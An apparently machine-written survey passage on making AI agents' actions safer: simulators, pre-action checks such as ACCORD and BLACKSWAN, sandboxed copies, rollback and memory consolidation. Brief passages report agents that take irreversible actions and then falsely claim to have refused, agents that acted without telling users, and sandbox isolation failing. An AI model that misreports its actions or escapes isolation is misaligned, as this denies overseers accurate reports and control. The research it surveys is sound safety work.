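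In Chen and Chen's experiment, by contrast, true outcomes helped all three models. The harness simulated every candidate action and put each result next to its action, so the model only had to compare them. Qian and colleagues let the agent decide when to simulate, which action to try, and what to do with the result. The tasks and models also differed, but the comparison suggests that building simulation into the harness is safer than offering it to the agent as an optional tool.

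### Training agents and their simulators

Agents might also learn to simulate better. In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulations built from real experience. Their system tried several sequences of actions in the environment from a given situation and recorded what happened. A language model then summarised these attempts as a piece of reasoning that describes the outcome of each option and picks the best. The agent learned to produce this kind of reasoning without trying the actions first. In a second stage, it practised by trial and error. During part of this practice, it saw the actual results of its plans and learned to correct its predictions.

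A model with 7 billion parameters initially completed 35.4% of ALFWorld games. It completed 78.9% after learning from 200 recorded games, and 92.5% after the second stage, or 89.1% in unfamiliar settings. When ordinary trial-and-error training replaced the second stage, the model completed about 87% in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. On a virtual Android phone, a larger model completed 40.7% of tasks of familiar kinds but only 22.9% of tasks of unfamiliar kinds.

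The agents' predictions improved much less than their success rates. Yu and colleagues had another model grade the predictions from 0 to 1. The ALFWorld agent's grade rose from 0.18 to 0.37 after the first stage and to 0.43 after the second. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length, scored 0.36 without this training but completed only 62.5% of the games. After its first stage, the trained agent completed 16 percentage points more games than DeepSeek-R1 with almost the same prediction grade. Yu and colleagues emphasise that agents with better simulations succeed more often, but some games may be easier both to predict and to win. Like the placebo test, these results suggest that much of the benefit comes from considering each option in an orderly way.

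Training the simulator can improve its predictions more directly. Li and colleagues report that trained world models predicted the next state in ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy after learning from about 20,000 trajectories. A simulated online shop was harder, and accuracy there was still rising at 70,000 trajectories. But overall accuracy can mislead, because a prediction may match a real shop page almost word for word and still omit the one product the agent needs. A loosely worded prediction that includes the product can lead the agent to click the correct item.

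A simpler option is to use a stronger model's predictions. When Chen and Chen gave Llama-8B Qwen-27B's simulations of the same candidates, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and the share of its choices that were impossible fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. The same simulations did not help Gemma-31B, which already had as much knowledge. Llama-8B's simulations lowered the accuracy of both larger models by about three points. Predictions seem to help when they come from a model with knowledge the agent lacks, so this option does not help a company whose agent already runs on the strongest model it can get.

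### Simulators written as code

The simulator can also be a program. Schwoebel and colleagues used programs to make exact 20-step predictions. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors and followed rules stated in advance, and they report that each test made the accepted programs substantially more accurate. The programs also gave correct answers for situations far outside the usual range, where a neural network trained on 10,000 examples got none right.

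If the agent has a record of earlier actions, it can test the program more strictly by running those actions through it and comparing each predicted observation with the recorded one. In *Memento 3*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept a program only if it reproduces every observation exactly. Their agent also writes its understanding of the rules in plain language, and a language model checks that the program follows them. If a prediction is wrong, the agent revises the rules or the code and runs the whole record through again, so a correction can't break something that used to work.

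The agent played ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Only real actions count against the score, so an agent gains by planning inside a simulator. The agent completed every level of all 25 public games and used 44% as many actions as people did.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov tested which parts of such a design matter. His earlier agent, from *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), combined a coded simulator, repeated simplification of the code, and exact replay, and completed 15 of the 25 games with GPT-5.5. The new study compared four versions: the first described the game in text, and each later version added one of the three elements to the one before it.

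In the main study, the full version scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more computing resources. Requiring a simulator without exact replay did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better. Using a stronger model or letting it reason for longer often made more difference than the choice of version. With a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, even the text version completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than people needed. The full version still scored higher and succeeded at a lower setting. Because that model came out after the games did, and Rodionov did not test it on unpublished games, the results may overstate how well it would handle new ones. They do suggest that a tested simulator helps weaker models most and helps least when a strong model can already work out the rules.

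Coded simulators are less accurate when the recorded play they are built from leaves out some of what determines what happens next. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators for old Atari games from recorded play, and chose among them by testing them on held-back recordings. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method, but it was still wrong more than half the time. The harness limited the effect of these errors by counting a goal as reached only when the agent reached it in the real game.

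A program can reproduce the record perfectly and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a game in which every wall seen so far stands in column 7. The rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both reproduce the record, but they give different predictions once a wall appears in another column. Replay rules out programs that contradict the record but doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain.

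The invoice agent has the same problem. A program that assumes duplicates and one that assumes half-deliveries would both reproduce last week's invoices exactly. If the agent initially considered duplicates four times as likely as half-deliveries, the odds are still four to one after a perfect replay. Only new evidence, such as the delivery notes, can change them.

A wrong program can also go uncorrected because of the actions it recommends. If the agent is sure that the second invoice is a duplicate, it has no reason to open the delivery notes, so it never sees the evidence against its program. To counter this, Zhao and colleagues propose keeping several programs that fit the record and choosing at random which one to follow. This works well in a game, but with real invoices, following the wrong program for a day could cost money. The agent should instead use the disagreement between the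 programs to decide what to look up.

The checks an agent runs before acting also need to be tested. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) describes a robot agent that writes predictions into its own program to notice when something goes wrong. The paper concludes that these self-written checks were worth acting on only after the agent had tested them against deliberate failures. Similarly, a company could add a genuine half-delivered order to a copy of its records and see whether the agent's simulator still predicts that cancelling is safe.

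### From households and games to invoices

Most of this evidence comes from settings where mistakes do little harm. In ALFWorld, an impossible action uses up one step and leaves the household unchanged. Games can also restart from any saved position, which is how the researchers obtained true outcomes for every candidate and how Dyna-Mind collected its training examples. An agent that has emailed a supplier can't go back to see how the supplier would have reacted to a different email. The tests also measure how many tasks an agent completes, not how many harmful actions a simulation would have stopped.

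The placebo test was also limited to three open-weight models, one environment and simulations of one step ahead. Chen and Chen note that larger commercial models, longer simulations or trained simulators might behave differently. The GPT-5 models' small gains in the test with exact copies are consistent with that possibility, but they don't show that newer models use simulation well.

Companies are harder to simulate than households because an agent can't see much of what matters. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to predict the hidden changes that an action set off in a company's systems. For instance, cancelling an invoice could lower Norvik's credit limit and delay the next delivery, and neither effect would appear on the screen where the agent made the change.

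People are hard to simulate as well. The survey describes a study that compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real participants across 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, which made the agents' work look easier than it was. If simulated suppliers are also too forgiving, a simulated Norvik will tend to accept a wrongful cancellation that the real company would dispute. A prediction that Norvik "does not object" is then poor evidence that cancelling is safe, even if the simulator handles the accounts perfectly.

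## Checking an action against the real environment or a copy of it

The invoice agent can open the delivery notes to check whether Norvik delivered once or twice, instead of predicting the answer. It can also cancel the invoice in a copy of the company's accounts and see what changes. Either way, what it observes can contradict an assumption that a language model's simulation would only repeat. But the delivery notes may be incomplete, and the copy of the accounts can't show how Norvik would respond to the cancellation.

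### Looking before writing

Read-only probing means looking up the facts that a write action depends on before executing it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, half of them in the simulated household of ALFWorld and half in AppWorld, where an agent manages a fictional person's email, calendar, shopping and other apps. In 11 of the 30 AppWorld failures, the agent had never looked up a fact it needed. In another 10, the agent already had the fact in its record but acted against it. In ALFWorld, the figures were 8 and 20. One agent that had to delete a payment card from every app that stored it deleted the card from one app and assumed that no other app had it.

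The ACCORD method pauses every write action. The harness identifies write tools from labels in AppWorld's interface, and in other environments a language model sorts the tools by their descriptions. When the main agent proposes a write, a second agent, called the grounding agent, receives the proposal, the task and the record so far. It picks out relevant facts from the record, looks up missing ones with read-only calls, and then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent sees the conflicting evidence and proposes something else. The grounding agent is supposed to pass on only what it observed, not its own reasoning. The two-store design of Active Epistemic Control follows the same principle.

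Suppose an agent has to order the items on a checklist and is about to check out. The grounding agent opens the shopping cart, finds three items left over from earlier browsing, and stops the order.

ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on AppWorld's harder "challenge" tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Asking GPT-5-mini to criticise and refine each action without looking anything up lowered its rate slightly, to 40.1%. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected actions because of incorrect assumptions about the apps.

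Most of ACCORD's benefit, though, came from telling the main agent to inspect content instead of guessing it and to explore the apps before starting. These instructions alone raised GPT-5-mini's rate on the challenge tasks to 60.4%, and the grounding agent added only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions raised the rate from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the grounding agent added another 6.0 points. A company might therefore start with the instructions, which make errors less likely but can't stop a write action that the agent has decided to take.

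### Looking for evidence against an action

In the earlier example of the dinner bill, a check that looks only for supporting evidence approves the wrong charge. Suppose the dinner cost €120 and the invitation lists four people, including the user, so the agent proposes to request €30 from each of the other three. The check finds the receipt, the four names and an account for each person, and the division is correct. But one guest cancelled by message, so the three remaining people, including the user, should pay €40 each.

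Oh and colleagues designed BLACKSWAN to look for the cancellation. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black one refutes it. Before each write action, the agent goes through three stages:

1. It states what the action should achieve. Here, everyone who came to dinner should pay an equal share.
2. It lists up to five specific ways in which this could turn out to be wrong, such as that somebody on the invitation did not come. Each suspicion has to concern a particular part of the proposed code, such as the list of recipients, which discourages vague worries.
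3. It looks for evidence about each suspicion, using its record and read-only calls. A search of the messages turns up the cancellation.

The agent must then mark each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle without acting. If it confirms even one, it withholds the action and drafts a new one that takes the evidence into account. Suspicions it can't settle don't block the action.

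The agent has to complete its list before it starts looking. Otherwise, Oh and colleagues argue, it tends to raise only doubts that it expects to resolve easily. When the agent proposes to end the task, it has to ask instead which part of the task is not done yet, because an agent that forgets a step never proposes a write action for the check to examine.

In one AppWorld task, an agent had to switch off the phone alarms for meetings that colleagues had cancelled by email. With both ACCORD and BLACKSWAN, the agent first found two emails headed "Cancel Meeting?". With ACCORD, it switched off the two matching alarms. The grounding agent then searched the inbox for "cancel", found the same two emails, and approved ending the task. With BLACKSWAN, before switching off any alarms, the agent flagged the possibility that somebody might have cancelled in other words. It searched for phrases such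 as "cannot make", found a third email, headed "Skip this time?", and switched off all three alarms.

In another task, the user asked whether they had recently returned a crescent wrench. ACCORD's grounding agent saw that the user had returned an "adjustable wrench" and still approved the answer "no", because the name didn't contain the word "crescent". BLACKSWAN prompted the agent to check the product type, which was "crescent wrench". The researchers chose both cases to illustrate the difference, so the cases don't show how often it matters.

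### What the tests found

Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN mainly on AppWorld with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. They ran the model with and without extended reasoning, in which it writes out long deliberations before answering. They rebuilt ACCORD from its description because its code was not public. The table shows the percentage of challenge tasks completed.

| Method | With extended reasoning | Without it |
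|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| Advice learned from training tasks | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| ACCORD, one worked example in the prompt | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| ACCORD, three worked examples | 71.9 | 69.3 |
| BLACKSWAN, one worked example | 84.7 | 81.5 |

The best published result for a rival method was 69.8%, which Jiang and colleagues reported for ACCORD with the same model. BLACKSWAN scored 14.9 points higher than that and 12.8 points higher than the rebuilt ACCORD with three worked examples. On the normal tasks, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 72.4% to 88.3%.

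BLACKSWAN also helped other models, including ones that ACCORD made worse. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% of the challenge tasks without a check, 76.7% with ACCORD and 83.5% with BLACKSWAN. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the rates were 12.2%, 8.6% and 27.6%. A weak model may therefore benefit from checking its own actions, although it still fails most of the tasks.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8% without extended reasoning. Part of the gain may come from facts about the shop that were in the prompts for the check but not in the agent's starting prompt, such as that every task was written for a product in the shop's catalogue. In ALFWorld, the agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time, and the check raised this to 99.5%.

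### Does refutation matter more than reasoning?

Oh and colleagues conclude that whether an agent looks for evidence for or against an action matters more than how much it reasons. Their main evidence is that BLACKSWAN did better without extended reasoning (81.5%) than every rival did with it. But BLACKSWAN differs from its rivals in many ways. A second experiment tested two of these differences separately by varying whether the agent looked for evidence against the action or for it, and whether it had to finalize its list of points before looking. The percentages are again for challenge tasks, without extended reasoning.

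| What the agent looked for | List fixed beforehand | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for refuting evidence added 5.6 points when the agent settled its list of things to check before searching, but almost nothing when it didn't. An agent that forms its doubts while it searches seems to check the same things however the question is worded.

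The weakest version of BLACKSWAN completed 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for the agent with no check. So about 25 of the 34 points that BLACKSWAN gained came from the rest of the design, which includes pausing before each write action, looking things up, and reading a tool's documentation before using it. Switching from confirmation to refutation accounts for about a sixth of the 34 points.

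Extended reasoning added 10.4 points for the agent with no check and 3.2 points for BLACKSWAN. The effect of refutation falls between these two figures, so the experiment doesn't show that refutation matters more than reasoning. The results better support the conclusion that looking things up helps more than thinking longer about what is already in the record. Without extended reasoning, BLACKSWAN wrote about 7,300 tokens per task, fewer than the 10,500 that ACCORD wrote with it, but BLACKSWAN read much more. The failure of self-criticism in Jiang and colleagues' tests is also consistent with this conclusion. However, none of these comparisons gave the methods equal compute, so some of BLACKSWAN's advantage may simply come from using more of it.

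### Cost and wrongly withheld actions

With extended reasoning, a challenge task cost $0.047 without a check, $0.130 with ACCORD and $0.447 with BLACKSWAN, which is 9.4 times the cost without a check. BLACKSWAN cost about $1.50 for each additional task completed. For GLM-5.3-Flash, which fails less often, the figure is about $5.40 at the same token prices. Under the cost rule for checks, either amount is worth paying to prevent a wrong payment, but not to prevent a mistake the user can correct in seconds.

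BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD, but Oh and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected actions were correct. The closest evidence concerns the action that ends a task. BLACKSWAN rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, so its rejections at this point were a sign of a real problem. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. The 2.9% is not a false-rejection rate, because some of those rejections may have led to the correction that made the task succeed.

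In these tests, a false rejection mostly just delays the agent, which can draft the action again. If the third new draft also fails the check, BLACKSWAN executes it anyway. ACCORD also lets write actions through after a set number of rejections. Letting these actions through makes sense in a benchmark, where an unfinished task counts as a failure. A company using either method for payments would have to change this rule, for example by sending a repeatedly rejected payment to the accountant.

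### What looking cannot settle

An agent can't learn from a search what the tool doesn't return. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* proves this for a common case, in which a user asks an agent to cancel "the" reservation for Sophia Silva, but two people may have that name. If every lookup gives the same results whether one reservation matches or two, no agent can cancel less often when two match than when one does, unless it first asks the user. Telling the agent to be more careful doesn't help, because it becomes equally cautious in both situations.

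The paper tested this with 16 kinds of request. When the search showed one match but reported a total of two, Claude Opus 5.5 and two recent GPT models always opened the other record and never took the action. When the search showed one match and didn't indicate that there was another, they took the action in 93% to 100% of runs. Older models were more sensitive to how a tool displayed its results. Across 36 of them, agents took the action in 54% of runs when the search included the other record only in the total, and in 20% when it listed both records.

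The remedy is often a better tool. In a simulated shop, the researchers added a customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A new lookup required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With this tool, the agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer. Similarly, if the company's delivery system shows only the latest delivery note for each order, the invoice agent can't tell from it whether Norvik delivered twice. Somebody has to change the system, or the agent has to ask the warehouse.

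### Trying the action in a copy

Reading the environment shows its state before an action, but not everything the action will change. In a trial run, the agent executes the action in a copy of the environment, and a person or program inspects what changed before anything happens in the original. Programmers have long made changes this way, on a separate branch of their code or in a staging database, a copy kept for testing. If the invoice agent cancels Norvik's second invoice in a staging copy of the accounts, the inspection might reveal that the cancellation also reopens an old order.

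The copy has to include more than files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's files but not its running programs leaves the two mismatched. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) clones the files, memory, running programs and network state together. To save time, the clone shares data with the original until one of them changes it. *TClone* (2026) lets an agent work in a live copy of a person's desktop while the person keeps using the original. Afterwards the system merges the files from both, and a person or a fixed policy resolves conflicts.

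Other designs borrow transactions from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction. The task's effects spread only after validation, and if validation fails, the system reverses or compensates for them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a transaction system that also covers messages. When the agent edits or deletes files, the changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real workspace. Cordon holds emails and other outgoing actions in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which sources. At the end of the task, it checks all of this together, then either commits the changes and releases the messages or discards everything.

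Checking the task as a whole can reveal problems that no single step shows. Suppose an agent has to find out why a website crashed. It reads the logs, which contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal on its own, but together they could carry the key into the message. Cordon can trace that path even if the summary has reworded the text.

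Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. Without protection, all 45 effects went through. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, while Cordon stopped all 45. This result is only weak evidence about other dangers, because the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk, and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation in such tests. On samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. The average time for a risky workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request, but fell to 23.6 seconds when the person rejected the risky ones, because rejection ended some tasks early.

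Discarding the shadow copy took a median of four milliseconds, and the agent's work could resume correctly in all 15 trials. It could not resume correctly in any trial when the files were restored with a standard command in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Git had not tracked many of the files the agent had created, so the command left them in place.

The isolation that protects the real environment can fail, as the evaluation group METR found in August 2026 when it investigated agents in an OpenAI evaluation.

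### Acting first and undoing later

An agent can also take an action in the real environment and reverse it if it turns out to be wrong. This needs no copy of the environment, and a correct action takes effect at once. But a wrong action does harm until somebody notices it, and the system needs a way to undo it.

Agents usually undo actions on outside services with a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) has developers declare in advance how to undo each action. The harness logs what the agent does and, if the task fails beyond repair, runs the undo actions in reverse order. The language model doesn't choose these actions, so it can't invent an undo step. Other designs rely more on the model. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM uses compensation steps that a language model writes when it plans the task.

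*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with snapshots, which are saved copies of the files and running programs on the agent's own machine. When the agent changes a remote database, Planarian saves the old values of the affected rows in the same transaction. It blocks any request it has no way to reverse. Planarian added 1% to 3% to the completion time of system administration and database tasks.

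Rolling back an action also leaves the agent's records out of date. If the invoice agent cancels an invoice and the system then reverses the cancellation, the agent's record still contains the observation that the invoice is cancelled, which was true when the agent made it but no longer is. Planarian therefore adds a note to the agent's input describing the restored state and what happened in the abandoned attempt, so that the agent can learn from the failure without mistaking its effects for the current state.

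Being able to go back can also help an agent explore. In a version of the game *Mario*, an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying scored 15 times as high within 100 steps as one that couldn't. In two other games, it scored 1.4 times as high. Taking snapshots without returning to them also raised scores somewhat, perhaps because it changed the timing of the games.

Starting again can work better than going back to a saved point. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five programming tasks, with five attempts at each task per method and the same token budget for both methods. Fresh starts succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts, while returning to promising snapshots succeeded in six. The snapshots preserved mistakes along with progress, and the new agent tended to build on a wrong solution instead of reconsidering it. It also had to work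 out what the previous agent had been doing. Snapshots did help on a task the researchers designed so that the progress was stored in a database outside the code, where they led to success in four of five attempts, compared with none for fresh starts.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents. Rollback of effects outside the system, such as payments, was even rarer. Most of the systems it covers can't trace which decisions a bad memory has influenced, so they can't identify which ones to reverse.

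Also, people can undo an action only if they know it happened. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, the researchers told 13 older agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted when the search reported a second match, and 11 of those told the user about it in at most half of cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

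### What no copy or undo can cover

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to restore it without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen the change or acted on it. If the invoice agent cancels an invoice in the company's own accounts, the cancellation may meet all three conditions until Norvik receives notice of it. A payment fails the second condition, and an email fails the third as soon as it arrives.

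They applied these ideas to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 333 only read, and they put 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help. He kept 75, rated 67 tools as less reversible than in the draft, and rated six as more reversible. Many of the disagreements were about whether to count side effects such as automatic notifications.

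Copies have the same limits. A cloned desktop can contain a mailbox but not the people who read the mail, and TClone relies on network restrictions, delayed release or a person's approval to control emails and payments. A company can inspect a message to Norvik while it is in Cordon's outbox, but can't find out how Norvik will respond. After releasing the message, Cordon can only record what happened and help with repairs. *BunshinRL* (2026) notes that restoring a local workspace can't undo effects outside it.

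A better model doesn't make these actions any easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only different tools can do that, such as a service that adds a way to cancel or a workflow that leaves the irreversible step until last. A company could have the bank hold each of the agent's payments until the next morning. Until then, the company could cancel a payment without anyone else's help.

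The world can also change between the test and the real action. Suppose a trial run at 9:00 shows that an invoice is unpaid, a colleague pays it at 9:05, and the agent pays it again at 9:10. A database can prevent this error if it accepts the agent's payment only when the record hasn't changed since 9:00. But it can't detect changes that nobody has recorded yet, such as a new delivery at the warehouse.

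Undoing an agent's action can also go wrong if someone else has made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had someone else edit it before they restored the agent's snapshot. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the remote service, which is rarely true of a company's accounts.

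Even a read-only probe can do something irreversible. For example, the address in a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recorded runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that served an attacker. Requiring approval before every write action would have caught 18 of the 29. Also requiring it before any contact with an unapproved destination, once the agent had read data, would have caught all 29. Each rule would have required about 1.6 approvals per ordinary run, so the second added almost no interruptions. Because these were replays, they can't show whether the person asked for approval would have spotted the attack.

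## Rewriting memory between sessions

Rewriting an agent's notes can introduce a false rule, such as the one about Norvik, but leaving them unchanged isn't safe either. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which facts changed after agents had learned them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory. During consolidation, when it has no task to finish, an agent can remove outdated notes, merge duplicates and look for patterns across sessions.

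### Preparing before the question arrives

Sleep-time compute is one of the simplest forms of this work. As Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, point out, a request often has two parts: a context c, such as a company's documents, and a question q about it. The context may be available hours before the question, so the model can start on it early:

c′ = S(c), before the question arrives

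a = T(q, c′), afterwards

S is the offline step, in which the model draws inferences from the context and rewrites it as c′. T is the reasoning that produces the answer a, and it can be much shorter than usual because the model has already done part of the work in S.

One of the test problems comes from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question, which comes later, is how many values of n up to 2,024 allow Bob to always win. A model can work out from the rules, before it sees the question, that Bob wins whenever n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. It then only has to count those values, and there are 809.

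The researchers split thousands of school-level problems and 60 competition problems in this way. With preparation, most models needed only about a fifth as much reasoning after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models tested, gained little. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

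The benefit shrinks when the question is hard to predict. Lin and colleagues sorted the school problems into five groups by the probability another language model assigned to each question, given its context. Preparation helped most in the most predictable group.

The benefit can also disappear when the model has time to reason after reading the question. With the largest token budgets, models without preparation did slightly better on the school problems, perhaps because the prepared notes contained distracting material. The same happened on real software projects, where an agent had to identify which files a new feature would change. With a small budget, the prepared agent used up to a third fewer tokens. With a large one, the unprepared agent chose files more precisely, while the prepared agent tended to edit too many.

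Preparation costs s tokens once, and reduces the tokens needed for each question from B to b. If a token costs t times as much while a user is waiting as it does offline, preparing for n questions pays when

n·t·(B − b) > s

Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and cuts each answer from 2,500 tokens to 500. If all tokens cost the same, the company needs more than 10 questions about the same documents to save money. If tokens used while a user waits cost 10 times as much as those used in advance, two questions are enough. Lin and colleagues assumed this tenfold difference when they calculated that, with 10 questions per context, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5.

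The paper's instructions to the model would be risky outside mathematics. The model has to write down every conclusion and hypothesis it can draw and, where it is uncertain, replace old facts with the most likely new ones. Most versions of the answering instructions then forbid it to recompute anything already in these notes, and only the most thorough version tells it to check them. This does little harm in a mathematics problem, whose context is complete and never changes. But "Norvik always bills twice" may be the most likely explanation of last week's invoices, and an agent with these instructions would store it as a fact and stop questioning it.

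### What happens during a dream

Anthropic's dreaming feature applies the same idea to an agent's own notes. According to *Dreams*, an Anthropic guide for developers, a Claude model reads one memory store, where the agent keeps its notes, and one to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganised store. This typically takes a few minutes to a few hours. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found in the transcripts. The developer can tell it what to focus on, such as coding style preferences, but instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect.

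Keeping the latest value works well for facts that change, such as Norvik's address. It is riskier when two entries disagree because one is a mistake. For example, the agent might read the delivery notes in March and record that Norvik ships orders in halves, then wrongly guess in May that Norvik bills twice. The transcripts would show which entry was based on evidence, but only if the developer included the March sessions among the 100.

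By default, the dream writes to a new store that starts as a copy of the old one. The developer can read the new store before attaching it to future sessions or deleting it. Anthropic's technical reference for the feature also describes a setting that skips this review and writes the result straight into the original store. If an error stops a dream that uses this setting, the store keeps whatever the dream had written by then, so the agent may begin its next session with half-rewritten notes.

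A developer can reverse such changes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and a way to restore an earlier version. Neither helps until somebody notices the problem, and reading the new store may not reveal it. A line about Norvik looks equally convincing whether it is based on 40 deliveries or two pairs of invoices, so the reviewer has to go back to the transcripts.

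Anthropic charges its standard token rates for dreams, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts. Its customers therefore don't get the tenfold discount on offline tokens that Lin and colleagues assumed, and a dream is worth running only if its benefits in later sessions cover its full price.

When Anthropic launched dreaming, it reported that completion rates had risen about sixfold in tests run by a customer, the legal AI company Harvey. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate, but the starting rate must have been below about 17%, because a completion rate can't exceed 100%. The announcement also doesn't separate the effect of dreaming from the effect of having a memory at all.

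### What notes achieve without dreaming

That distinction matters because notes alone can help a great deal. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes tests of notes and of dreaming. In one test, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it learned the correct answer and could write a note for later. Every question began a new session, so only the notes carried over. According to a Korean summary of the research, 박's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.644 and 0.833.

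According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, the older Sonnet 4.6 left its notes as scattered files of untested guesses, while most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and the evidence for it. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Stronger models did better without detailed rules. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory when Anthropic told them to record only failures.

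Anthropic also compared two models after about 10,000 steps of the video game *Pokémon Red*. Sonnet 3.7 recorded every battle, item and character. It had 413 files in 225 folders and had earned one of the badges that mark progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level summary, and had earned four badges. It kept plans and tested rules, and left out whatever the screen already displayed, such as the player's money and position. Fable 5 is a much newer and far stronger model, so its tidier notes can't explain the whole difference. But Sonnet 3.7's notes clearly hindered it, because they went out of date as the game changed. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game.

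### The building on the wrong side of the mountain

Even good notes can contain a mistake, and a later session will tend to trust it. In another *Pokémon Red* run, Claude had to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who jumps off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they came by and can't climb back up. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a nearby building, as its landmark, but wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side.

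When Claude left the building, it therefore thought it had already passed the mountain and recorded Mount Moon as finished. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west. It fell back to the earlier road three times, wrote that it should stop going round in circles, and continued only because the harness sent an automatic reply. It then went back to the previous city to heal and never reached the next one.

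Anthropic ran a dream on the memory folder that contained the wrong location. Claude compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to the mountain and reached the next city.

The correction was possible because the harness had kept the raw record. There was plenty of evidence during the failed run that something was wrong, but Claude interpreted each fall to fit the note. During the dream, it could compare the note with what it had observed before writing it. If the harness had kept only the notes, Claude would have had the false location and "Mount Moon finished", which agree with each other, and no record that contradicted them.

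Some memory systems discard this evidence. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) describes how Mem0, a memory system for agents, sends each new part of a conversation to a model that extracts separate facts. Mem0 stores those facts and drops the original wording. If the extraction is wrong, reviewing the stored facts later cannot recover what the user wrote. Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Managed Agents stores transcripts until the developer deletes them, so customers who require that Anthropic retain no data cannot use most of the service. An invoice log may also contain bank details that the company would prefer not to keep.

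Even a complete transcript can't help correct an error about something the agent never looked at. Claude's transcripts contained the building's true position, but the invoice agent's log contains no delivery notes. At best, a dream could find that the rule about Norvik is based on two cases and mark it as unverified.

The *Pokémon* run is also a single case. It shows that a dream can repair a damaging note, but not how often dreams find such notes or how often they replace a correct note with a wrong one.

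### Building a wiki from the record

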